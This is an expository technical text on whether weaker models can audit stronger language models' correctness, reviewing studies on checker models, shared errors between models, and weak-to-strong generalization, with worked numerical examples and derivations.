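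The theory also applies to language models if the yes-or-no outcome is whether an answer is right. The *target* is the model that answers, and its confidence in its answer replaces the predictor's probability. The *checker* is the model that judges the answer, and it replaces the auditor, though in some studies it is the stronger model. Under 0-1 loss, the target's self-estimate is one minus its confidence, so the checker has an advantage if its estimate of the probability that the answer is right has a lower squared error than the target's confidence.

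### What it means to beat a model's confidence

A common way to measure confidence is to show the target its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and take the probability it gives to "yes". This probability is often far from the actual chance that the answer is correct. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models' confidence in their own answers was largely unrelated to whether the answers were right. Models gave some wrong answers up to 60% confidence when these were presented as their own, but close to zero when a user supplied them. *BAS* (2026) found severe overconfidence even in frontier models on hard tasks, and found that a less accurate model's confidence can be more reliable than a more accurate model's.

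A checker may need very little information to beat an overconfident target's stated confidence. Suppose a target is 95% confident in half its answers and 85% confident in the rest, but only 80% of the first group and 60% of the second are right. A checker that ignores the answers and always estimates a 70% chance of being right has a mean squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.2425 for the target's confidence. But anyone with past outcomes could recalibrate the target by reading 95% as 80% and 85% as 60%. That would lower the target's error to 0.20, slightly better than the checker's.

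Most studies of language models report the accuracy of the checker's verdicts, the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and the fraction of answers that are right), and AUROC, rather than squared error. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

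Recalibration can improve accuracy and calibration error, but it doesn't change AUROC as long as it keeps the answers in the same order. In the example, the target's AUROC is 0.62 before and after the correction. If higher confidence goes with more right answers, a checker whose only useful information was the target's confidence could not exceed 0.62. A clearly higher AUROC is then evidence that the checker uses information the confidence lacks, though it doesn't measure the size of the advantage.

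### Checkers trained on past answers

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) collected answers from models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Most of the questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects. For each target model, they trained checkers on about 10,000 answers labelled right or wrong and tested them on about 3,500 others. Some checkers received the question and the target's full answer, and others received only the question.

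The next table gives the AUROC for two large models, each trained to judge its own answers and the other's. Qwen2.5-72B answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama3-70B 78.3%.

| Checker | Target | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |

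Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did, and Llama judged both sets of answers about equally well. If a model had private information about its own mistakes, it should judge its own answers best. Xiao and colleagues found no consistent advantage for self-judgment in other models either, with or without training, and concluded that the checker's ability matters more. Accuracy would have hidden most of this, because when the checkers saw only the question, their verdicts on Llama's answers were right 78.2% and 77.6% of the time, about the same as declaring every answer right.

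The clearest test of a gap in ability used three sizes of one model, Gemma3. The largest, with 27B parameters, answered 78.8% of the questions correctly, so a checker that approved every answer would also be right 78.8% of the time. After training, the 4B model judged the answers correctly 79.4% of the time, the 12B model 81.2%, and the 27B model itself 82.5%. The 4B model's gain over approving everything is about twenty more correct verdicts in 3,500. These results support the worry that a much weaker checker from the same family adds little, although accuracy alone can't show whether it could still rank the answers by how likely they are to be correct.

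Another experiment was more favorable to small checkers. Xiao and colleagues trained one Qwen3-8B checker on the past answers of eight models, including Llama3-70B. On Llama3-70B's answers, the checker had an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.584 for Llama3-70B's own confidence. Its calibration error was 0.025, compared with 0.200. Recalibrating Llama3-70B's confidence could remove most of the difference in calibration error, but not the difference in AUROC.

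Training Llama3-70B on labelled examples of its own answers is a stronger remedy than recalibration, because the model can then use the whole question and answer. This training raised its AUROC for predicting its own errors to 0.788. A Qwen3-8B checker trained only on Llama3-70B's answers reached 0.803, and one trained on answers from eight models reached 0.849. So a model with about a ninth of the parameters estimated the larger model's errors at least as well as the larger model did after similar training. This doesn't show that weaker models can do so in general, since Qwen3-8B is newer and size is only a rough guide to ability. The same training settings may also suit an 8B model better than a 70B one.

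The checker's advantage shrinks when the target's own confidence is already good. The same checker was tested on answers from Qwen3-32B, which it had not seen in training. Its AUROC was 0.877, against 0.861 for Qwen3-32B's own confidence, and its calibration error was 0.029, against about 0.07. Most of the improvement is therefore in calibration, and recalibrating Qwen3-32B's confidence might achieve that without a checker.

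The checker gets part of its information from the wording of the target's explanation, such as "I believe" in place of a plain statement. With Llama3.1-8B as the target, the checker trained on eight models had an AUROC of 0.781 from the question alone, 0.852 when it also received the chosen option, and 0.890 when it received the full text of the answer. An auditor can use the wording even if it couldn't answer the question itself, and the target's stated confidence does not fully reflect it.

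Training on labelled outcomes also allows much simpler checkers. In *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) used logistic regression and a small neural network to predict whether a language model would misread idioms, metaphors and similar expressions. The classifiers received only measures of how unexpected each word of the question was to the target model, not the model's answer. On several larger models, classifiers fitted to simpler measures, such as the average probability of the question's words, caught no errors, while those with the richer measures caught some. Poor calibration does not explain the difference, because both sets of classifiers were trained the same way. But the simpler measures describe how familiar the question is, not how confident the target is in its answer, so the study doesn't test the self-estimate.

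*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compares other predictors with the target model's confidence in itself. For each benchmark, it asked a representative model, the target, twenty times for a yes-or-no judgment of its own correctness and used the share of "yes" replies as its confidence. The average judgment of all the models predicted the target's correctness better than the target's own confidence did in every case but one, where the two were nearly equal. Measured by AUROC, a classifier given only the question's text matched or beat the target's confidence on three of six benchmarks, and a classifier given the text of the attempted answer beat it on two others. The average includes models stronger than the target, but the classifiers were separate from the target and received only text.

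### Checkers without labelled outcomes

A second model can also check an answer without any training for the job. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how surprising a second model finds the target's answer. The second model receives the question and the answer and assigns a probability $p_t$ to each successive piece of the answer, given everything before it. For an answer of $T$ pieces, its surprise is

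$$\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Big).$$

The surprise is 2 if every piece has probability 0.5, and 100 if every piece has probability 0.01. In one example, Llama-3-8B wrongly gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and Qwen2.5-7B assigns a low probability to "1942".

They compared this surprise with the target's own entropy, which measures how spread out its probabilities were as it wrote the answer. They also tried the second model's entropy over the same answer. The table gives the mean AUROC over 14 or 15 model pairs per task. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, with or without a passage to consult, and GSM8K contains grade-school math problems.

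| Task | Target's own entropy | Second model's surprise | Second model's entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.595 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
| TriviaQA with a passage | 0.732 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
| TriviaQA without a passage | 0.779 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
| GSM8K | 0.584 | 0.623 | 0.621 |

On MMLU the second model's surprise is clearly more informative, and order-preserving recalibration can't explain the gap because it doesn't change AUROC. But the second model was at least as accurate as the target in every pair, so the experiment doesn't test a weaker checker, as Gorbett and Jana acknowledge. In all five pairs with accuracies within five percentage points of each other, the target's own entropy was more informative than the second model's surprise. When Qwen2.5-7B (65% accurate) checked Mistral-7B (64%) on TriviaQA with a passage, Qwen's surprise had an AUROC of 0.42 and Mistral's entropy had one of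 0.85.

Gorbett and Jana conclude that on MMLU a difference in training matters more than a difference in ability, because the surprise worked about as well for pairs six points apart as for pairs 47 points apart. That conclusion is reasonable for the pairs in which the second model was clearly better, but it gives little reason to expect the method to work when the second model is weaker. On TriviaQA with a passage, the method did improve as the gap in ability grew.

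There are also better measures of the target's uncertainty than its entropy. One is how much ten answers sampled from the target differ in meaning. Among pairs more than five points apart, this measure had a higher AUROC than the second model's surprise on GSM8K (0.728 against 0.623) and both versions of TriviaQA, though not on MMLU. It requires generating ten extra answers, whereas measuring surprise takes one reading by the second model. A checker that outperforms one measure of confidence may therefore do worse than another, even when neither measure needs recalibration.

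Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, varied the ability of both the checker and the model being checked. Fourteen open models with 2B to 72B parameters, plus GPT-4o, answered 4,444 questions in math, general knowledge and reasoning, and each then judged answers from all fifteen. The checkers had no special training. They received the question and the full answer, wrote out their reasoning, and gave a verdict. For each question and answering model, the researchers chose four right and four wrong answers where possible. Recognizing hard questions therefore helped a checker little, and it had to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

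As the targets became stronger, the checkers caught substantially fewer of their wrong answers and accepted slightly more of their right ones. More capable checkers were usually better, but how much better depended on the difficulty of the question. The benefit was roughly proportional to the checker's ability on medium questions and small on easy ones. On hard questions there was no benefit until the checker's ability passed some threshold. Zhou and colleagues found that in some settings GPT-4o was no more useful than Qwen2.5-7B, because neither helped much.

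*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) covered 37 models with 0.5B to 72B parameters, and its checkers were also untrained and received the question and the answer. The study measured how much accuracy rose when only the answers that the checker approved were kept. If a target is right 60% of the time, and the checker approves 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, then 82% of the approved answers are right, a gain of 22 points. Gains were largest when the two models came from different families and smallest when a model checked itself. More accurate models were more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Recent models may gain little from checking themselves partly because they already do so while answering. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the Qwen3 models' answers.

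A user could also raise accuracy by dropping the answers the target is least confident in, so a gain of this kind does not by itself establish an advantage in the theory's sense. The next table shows which studies compare the checker with that alternative.

| Study | Was the checker weaker? | What it received | Trained on labelled outcomes? | Compared with the target's own confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
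| Xiao and colleagues | In some pairs | Question, or question and answer | Mostly | Yes, not recalibrated |
| Mi and colleagues | Yes, a small classifier | Target's surprise at the question | Yes | No |
| *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* | A separate text classifier | Question, or also the attempted answer | Yes | Yes, by AUROC |
| Gorbett and Jana | Never | Question and answer | No | Yes, by AUROC |
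| Zhou and colleagues | In some pairs | Question and answer | No | No |
| Lu and colleagues | In some pairs | Question and answer | No | No |

The most direct test would compare the squared error of the checker's estimates with that of the target's recalibrated confidence, but none of the studies in the table reports this comparison. Xiao and colleagues recalibrated their checkers but not the targets. On TriviaQA, a checker trained on MMLU had a calibration error of 0.105. Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 0.031 and raised the checker's accuracy from 82.8% to 84.4%, while its AUROC stayed at 0.896. The target's confidence had a calibration error of 0.155 and an AUROC of 0.839. Recalibrating it would probably have closed much of the gap in calibration, but not the gap in AUROC.

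### Mistakes that models share

A model checking another's answers can miss an error because it would have made the same one. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models share errors on two public leaderboards in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with one third by chance. On the other, which had 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models that were both wrong agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement could come from errors in the answer key, because models that all gave the true answer would be counted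 as making the same mistake.

An invented example shows how much shared mistakes reduce a weaker checker's ability to detect errors. A target model is right on 80% of four-option questions and is 80% confident in every answer. The checker answers the same questions and flags the target's answer whenever their answers differ. It is right on only 60% of the questions, because it fails on 80% of those the target gets wrong and 30% of those the target gets right.

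Suppose that two wrong answers coincide 60% of the time, as in Kim, Garg and colleagues. Then 30% of the answers flagged by disagreement are wrong, compared with 15% of the others. A flagged answer is still more likely to be right than wrong, so the checker should adjust the estimated error rate instead of overruling the target. The checker's best advantage is about 0.0055. If wrong answers coincided only a third of the time, as they would by chance, the advantage would be about 0.020. If they always coincided, only 14% of the flagged answers would be wrong, compared with 22% of the others, so disagreement would be evidence that the target was right.

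The same arithmetic explains a bias that Kim, Garg and colleagues found when they graded models by how often their answers matched a judge's. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers as right when it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own were wrong. In the example, the checker agrees with 66% of the target's answers, so it would estimate the target's accuracy at 66% instead of 80%.

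Adding more small models doesn't necessarily help. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models with 3B to 72B parameters to estimate quantities such as a person might work out on the back of an envelope. They split each error into a part common to all of a model's answers to a question and a part that varied between attempts. The common part accounted for about 91% of the variance, so averaging thirty answers from one model reduced its error by only 1.7%. Answers from different models had errors with a correlation of 0.59. For $N$ answers with correlation $\rho$, the number of independent answers that would be equally informative is

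$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho},$$

which for thirty answers is only about 1.65. Thirty small models may therefore agree closely on an estimate that is far off, and their agreement with a larger model would be weak evidence that it is right.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also fitted a linear correction using questions with known answers. It removed the models' average bias but not their errors on particular questions.

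Shared errors may matter less on other tasks. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), three frontier models judged whether AI agents' work met written criteria. The models' errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. These overlaps are higher than they seem, because even independent judges share some errors. If overlap means the shared errors as a fraction of all cases that either judge got wrong, two independent judges who each err 20% of the time would overlap by 11%. The three models were also of similar ability, so the result provides little evidence about a weak judge checking a strong one.

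When checkers make different mistakes, a user can combine them, though some deserve more weight than others. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combines several weak checkers to choose among a model's sampled answers. The generation-verification gap is the difference between how often at least one of a model's several answers is right and how often the system picks a right one. The method narrowed this gap by 14.5% on average and did better than a majority vote.

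Shared difficulty can even help a checker that has labelled outcomes. In Xiao and colleagues' question-only experiment on Llama3.1-8B, a checker trained only on that model's record had an AUROC of 0.735, while one trained on the records of eight models had 0.781. If several other models get a question wrong, the target is more likely to get it wrong too. A checker can learn this from past results without being able to answer the question.

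## How does auditing relate to weak-to-strong generalization?

Most of the small checkers that were better than a larger model's own confidence at predicting its errors had been trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong. Researchers also use weak models as teachers, training a strong model on labels the weak one produced. If the strong model ends up more accurate than its teacher, this is called *weak-to-strong generalization*. Teaching and auditing are easy to confuse because both pair a weak model with a strong one and depend on where the two disagree, but either model can be wrong when they disagree.

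### Learning from a weaker teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced the experiment at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as a stand-in for a future in which people will have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. They fine-tuned a small language model on true labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. Separately, they fine-tuned the larger model on true labels to see how well it could do.

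Burns et al. measured success by the *performance gap recovered*. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model is right 90% of the time after training on true labels and 75% after training on the weak model's labels. The strong model has then recovered 15 points of a 30-point gap, or half. The models all came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest.

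| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% for some pairs closer in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% |

The experiments on language benchmarks tested an extra term in the training loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this term raised the median gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

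The students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must also have copied some of the teachers' mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the share of the performance gap recovered on the language benchmarks by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires true labels. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them.

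Later methods have recovered much more of the gap on small models. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a 0.5B-parameter teacher and a 4B-parameter student judged which of two chat replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents working in parallel for five days recovered 97%. One of the agents' best methods gave no significant gain when the researchers tried it on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. The agents never saw the true labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against those labels. The true labels therefore influenced the choice of method, even though they weren't used to train the student.

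### A useful auditor can be a useless teacher

In a weak-to-strong experiment, the student's only labels for the task come from the teacher, so those labels have to convey what the task is. An auditor needs only some information about the errors that remain in a finished predictor, because it checks that predictor against true outcomes.

The two-hospital example shows how different these requirements are. The weak model there predicts 0.6 for every patient at hospital A and 0.4 for every patient at B. As an auditor, it can use the hospital's name to find the strong predictor's 0.1 error. Suppose it instead teaches a strong model that receives patients' medical records without the hospital's name. The patients with a true rate of 0.9 or 0.7 come equally from A and B, so the weak model's labels for them average 0.5, as do its labels for the other patients. The student learns to predict 0.5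 for everyone and has a squared loss of 0.25, slightly worse than its teacher's 0.24. If the student does receive the hospital's name and fits the labels exactly, it just copies its teacher.

Weak-to-strong generalization works best when the strong model has difficulty learning the weak model's mistakes, whereas an audit works best when the weak model can easily learn the strong model's mistakes. A pair of models can meet either condition without the other.

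### One identity for both settings

Let $s$ be the strong model's prediction and $w$ the weak model's. The weak model's miss, $y-w$, is the strong model's miss, $y-s$, plus the difference between the two predictions, $s-w$. Squaring and averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}[(y-w)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(y-s)^2]+\mathbb{E}[(s-w)^2]+2\,\mathbb{E}[(y-s)(s-w)].$$

The left side is the weak model's error, and the first term on the right is the strong model's error. The next term is the *misfit*, which is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. The last term is the *cross term*. If we call the strong model's improvement over the weak one its *gain*, the identity becomes

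$$\text{gain}=\text{misfit}+2\,\mathbb{E}[(y-s)(s-w)].$$

This is true of any two predictors, regardless of size or training. We can measure misfit without true outcomes because it depends only on the two sets of predictions. The cross term determines whether the misfit overstates or understates the gain.

### Why the gain can be at least the misfit

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) gives conditions under which the cross term cannot be negative, so the gain is at least the misfit. In the paper's model, each network's inner layers are already fixed and turn every case into a list of numbers, and fine-tuning only fits a function of those numbers. Let $V$ be the set of predictors that the strong model can reach this way.

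The result assumes that $V$ is convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two predictors in $V$ is also in $V$. It also assumes that $V$ contains the true probability $p^*$ and that training finds the predictor in $V$ with the smallest misfit to the weak model. It places no conditions on the weak model.

To prove the result, take a small number $t$ between 0 and 1 and move the student's prediction a fraction $t$ of the way towards the truth, which gives $s+t(p^*-s)$. This predictor is in $V$ because $V$ is convex. Its misfit can't be lower than the student's, which is already the lowest possible, so

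$$\mathbb{E}[(s-w)^2]+2t\,\mathbb{E}[(p^*-s)(s-w)]+t^2\,\mathbb{E}[(p^*-s)^2]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[(s-w)^2].$$

Subtract the misfit from both sides, divide by $t$, and let $t$ shrink to zero. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}[(p^*-s)(s-w)]\ge 0.$$

Replacing $p^*$ with $y$ doesn't change this average, because the outcome is 1 with probability $p^*$ in each kind of case. The cross term is therefore at least zero, which proves the theorem.

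If $V$ contains every weighted sum of the strong model's internal numbers, we can also move away from the truth by making $t$ negative. The same argument then shows that the cross term is at most zero, so the gain equals the misfit.

The theorem's convexity assumption holds when fine-tuning changes only a final linear layer and the loss is squared, but it usually fails when training changes the whole network. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) compares the two bounds in its appendix and states that its own bound does not require convexity. If $V$ contains the weak model, the best fit is an exact copy of the weak model. The theorem still holds, but the misfit and the gain are both zero. In this theory, then, a student improves on its teacher only because it cannot represent all of the teacher's mistakes.

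The assumption that the student can reach the truth matters most. The student that doesn't receive the hospital's name violates it, and its misfit is 0.01 while its gain is −0.01. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for students that can only get close to the truth, which subtracts correction terms from the guaranteed gain. The student without the hospital's name could get within 0.01 of the true rates in mean squared error by predicting 0.8 and 0.2. But the correction terms add up to 0.14, more than the weak model's error of 0.09 relative to the true rates, so the bound doesn't guarantee any gain in this case.

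### How closely the gain matches the misfit

Charikar and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data, where the target was a random five-layer network. The weak model's inner layers came from a two-layer network and the strong model's from an eight-layer one. Over 100 fine-tuning tasks, the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit, as the algebra predicts, because the final layer was linear.

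Charikar and colleagues then used real data on the physical properties of molecules. The strong model was a twelve-layer language model trained on chemical notation, and the weak models were much smaller versions trained for two rounds instead of 100. If the gain equaled the misfit, the student's error would be the weak model's error minus the misfit. The researchers conclude that the misfit accurately describes the gain here too, but their numbers match less exactly for one property, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat.

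| Size of the weak model's layers | Weak error minus misfit | Student's actual error |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.897 | 1.071 |
| 64 | 1.062 | 1.144 |
| 32 | 1.062 | 1.130 |
| 8 | 1.196 | 1.240 |

For all eight weak models tested, the student's error exceeded this difference by 0.04 to 0.17, so the misfit overstated the gain each time. If all three errors were measured on the same molecules, this excess is the cross term, so the weak models' predictions contained some information about the students' mistakes. The difference is still a useful guide, because the weak model with the smallest difference also produced the best student.

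Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the theorem to cross-entropy, another name for logarithmic loss. Their misfit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(s\,\|\,w)=s\log\frac{s}{w}+(1-s)\log\frac{1-s}{1-w},$$

which is the extra logarithmic loss someone would expect from predicting $w$ if $s$ were the true probability. If the reachable set is convex and contains the truth, and the student minimizes the average of $D(s\,\|\,w)$, the reduction in cross-entropy is at least this average. The order of $s$ and $w$ matters because the divergence is not symmetric. Ordinary training on weak labels puts the teacher's prediction first, so this theorem does not cover it.

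Another difficulty is that the set of logistic regressions is not convex, because the average of two of them is usually not a logistic regression. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of $k$ logistic regressions on top of the strong model's fixed layers. Their guarantee has an error term that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$.

With $k=100$, the gain closely matched the misfit on artificial data, though the match became noisier with 100 classes. On four language datasets, a small version of GPT-2 taught three larger versions. As the student's size increased, its misfit rose and its test loss fell. Image classifiers showed the same pattern. But on the real datasets, the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of the difference to targets that the strong models could not represent, since even strong models trained on true labels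 still had a sizable test loss. When they replaced the true labels with the best strong model's predictions, which guarantees that a strong model can represent the target, the gain matched the misfit more closely. This supports their explanation, but the gain is then measured against a model's predictions instead of the outcomes a user cares about.

### When multicalibration makes the gain equal the misfit

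An auditor with true outcomes can measure the cross term directly. The difference $s-w$ lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the two predictions, so it is a test that the auditor can use. The cross term is twice the amount by which the strong predictor fails it. If the strong predictor's multicalibration error is at most $\alpha$ on a class of tests that includes $s-w$, then

$$|\,\text{gain}-\text{misfit}\,|\le 2\alpha.$$

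This follows from the identity by algebra and is not a theorem from the papers on either subject. It doesn't require convexity or depend on how the strong model was trained. Charikar and colleagues determine the sign of the cross term without outcomes, but they have to assume that the student can represent the true function. Multicalibration makes that assumption unnecessary, but checking for multicalibration requires outcomes.

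Checking $s-w$ is simpler than it seems. If the strong predictor is calibrated, $y-s$ averages zero among the cases with each prediction, so $\mathbb{E}[(y-s)\,s]$ is zero. Only the weak model's part is left, and

$$\text{gain}=\text{misfit}-2\,\mathbb{E}[(y-s)\,w].$$

So it is enough for the strong predictor to be calibrated and to pass one test that depends only on the inputs, namely the weak model's prediction. Passing every such test in some class is called *multiaccuracy*, which is weaker than multicalibration. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) explains that multiaccuracy ties a predictor to the outcomes only over the span of its tests, meaning their weighted sums. Multiaccuracy alone guarantees nothing about $s-w$, because $s$ may lie outside that span.

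In the two-hospital example, the strong predictor is calibrated but fails the test on the weak model's prediction.

| Hospital | Strong prediction | Weak prediction | True rate | Strong minus weak | (True rate − strong) × (strong − weak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | +0.2 | +0.02 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.4 | −0.04 |
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.04 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 | +0.02 |

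The squared differences between the predictions average 0.10, and the last column averages −0.01. The identity is therefore

$$0.24=0.16+0.10-0.02.$$

The misfit is 0.10, but the gain is only 0.08. With cross-entropy, the test is the difference between the two predictions' log-odds, and the corresponding equation is 0.67 = 0.50 + 0.21 − 0.04.

If we correct the strong predictor to the true rates, it passes every test, and the identity becomes

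$$0.24=0.15+0.09.$$

The gain and the misfit are now both 0.09.

Błasiok and colleagues' theorem on network size implies that a large network with nearly the lowest loss for its size should usually come close to this equality between gain and misfit. If its multicalibration error on the tests that small networks can compute is at most 0.01, its gain over a small enough weak model is within 0.02 of the misfit.

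### What a disagreement says about the strong model

Correcting the strong model removed all of its systematic error but lowered the misfit, its disagreement with the weak model, only from 0.10 to 0.09. Most of that disagreement came from the strong model's better medical knowledge, which the correction did not change. The amount of disagreement is therefore a poor measure of how wrong the strong model is.

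The difference between the misfit and the gain is more informative. If we want to know how far to move the strong prediction towards the weak one, the fraction that gives the lowest squared error is

$$\frac{\text{misfit}-\text{gain}}{2\times\text{misfit}}.$$

Before the correction, this fraction is 0.02/0.20, or 0.1, so the best blend moves the strong prediction a tenth of the way towards the weak one. After the correction it is zero, so the best blend is the strong prediction alone. If the two models were equally accurate, the fraction would be one half.

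For plain yes-or-no answers, the same reasoning gives the chance that the strong model is right when the two disagree. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, so the strong model is right in a fraction

$$\frac12+\frac{\text{gain}}{2\times\text{disagreement rate}}$$

of them. In the example, the weak model is wrong 40% of the time and the strong model 20%, and their rounded answers differ for half the patients. The strong model is therefore right in 70% of the disagreements. It is also right in 90% of the agreements. A disagreement therefore triples the chance that the strong model is wrong, from 10% to 30%.

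Before the correction, the disagreement between the two predictions also happens to be larger for the patients with the higher expected squared loss. The predictions are 0.4 apart for patients whose expected loss is 0.22, and 0.2 apart for those whose expected loss is 0.10. An auditor with past outcomes could learn this and get the full advantage of 0.0036. After the correction, the predictions are 0.3 apart for everyone, so the size of the disagreement can't be used to tell which patients have a higher expected loss.

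A predictor can have consistent errors even when the gain equals the misfit. In the variant where the strong model is underconfident at A and overconfident at B, half the patients at each hospital fall ill. The weak model's only input is the hospital, so it predicts 0.5 for everyone. Its error is 0.25 and the strong model's is 0.16, so the gain is 0.09, which equals the misfit. But the strong model is off by 0.1 for every patient, and the auditor can still get the advantage of 0.0036 found earlier. The equality shows only that the strong model passes one test. The weak model lost the useful information by reducing the hospital's name to a prediction of the outcome.

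Even when the strong model fails the test, comparing the gain with the misfit is an inefficient way to discover it. In the original example, $(y-s)(s-w)$ has an average of −0.01 and a standard deviation of about 0.14 for one patient, so an auditor needs about 780 patients with known outcomes to put the average two standard errors from zero. Testing the residuals by hospital takes about 60 patients. The first test needs more because most of $s-w$ reflects medical differences between patients, which are unrelated to the strong predictor's errors and only add noise.

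A student can disagree with the weak model by the same amount whether it is more or less accurate, so true outcomes are needed to tell which. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for students whose predictions are a linear function of the labels. In their example, the inputs are three independent coin tosses, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each worth 1 or −1. The weak model's labels are $2u+z+v$. The student can represent $u$ and $z$ but not $v$, so it learns $2u+z$, and the misfit is 1. If the target is $\tfrac12u+v$, the student has dropped a correct term, and its error is 4.25 against the weak model's 3.25. If the target is $-\tfrac12u-v$, the dropped term was a mistake, and the student's error is 8.25 against 11.25. Everything observable without outcomes is the same in both cases, but the gain is −1 in the first and 3 in the second.

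Li and Cai show that when this kind of student finds the closest fit to the labels, its gain is exactly the part of the weak model's error that the student cannot represent, minus the part of the target that it cannot represent. Charikar and colleagues assume the second part is zero, so the gain in their result is never negative.

We also can't assume that the larger model is the better one. In their artificial experiment, Charikar and colleagues reversed the roles and had the eight-layer network teach the two-layer one. The misfit then almost exactly equaled the student's loss of accuracy. This follows from the identity, because if the teacher's labels are the truth, every disagreement is the student's mistake and the gain is minus the misfit. The same thing happened with the smaller network as teacher when the researchers cut the data for training the inner layers from ten tasks with 2,000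 examples each to five tasks with 250. With so little data, the smaller network learned the better representation.

### Other explanations of the gains

The identity holds whatever causes a student to improve on its teacher, but the cause affects which disagreements an auditor should trust. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) explain the improvement by the similarity between cases. Suppose that most cases with a wrong label are similar to many cases with a right one, and that the student usually gives similar cases the same answer. Copying the teacher's mistakes would then make the student get many correctly labeled cases wrong too, which would raise its training loss, so it corrects the mistakes instead. The same effect can extend to cases the teacher left unlabeled, if they are similar enough to labeled ones.

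Lang and colleagues tested this on movie reviews. The teacher was a rule that labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and gave no label if the counts were equal. The student was a linear classifier that received a pretrained network's summary of each review.

| Reviews with a label | Teacher's error | Student's disagreement with the teacher | Student's error |
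|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 12% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 29% | 35% |

By the formula for yes-or-no answers, the student was right in roughly 79% of its disagreements with the teacher on negative reviews, but in only about 47% on positive ones. These shares are approximate because the student's figures are the worst of five training runs. So even with the same task and models, a disagreement was good evidence against the teacher on negative reviews, while on positive reviews the two were about equally likely to be right. On the reviews without a label, the student was wrong on 16% of negative reviews and 29% of positive ones, much better than guessing.

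The same reasoning applies to an auditor with the roles exchanged. If the strong model's mistakes look to the auditor much like its correct answers, the auditor can't flag the mistakes without also flagging many correct answers. The auditor can find the most mistakes when they form a distinct group, as they did at the two hospitals.

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) identifies three ways a student can improve on its teacher. The teacher may overfit noise in its training data, and the student can smooth some of it out. The student may also be better at weighting the features of the data. Or it may learn the easy parts of the task from the teacher and the hard parts from its own earlier training. When the student and teacher disagree only because the student has smoothed out noise, their disagreement contains no information about the student's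 errors. When the student relies on features that the teacher can't compute, the teacher can't audit how the student uses them.

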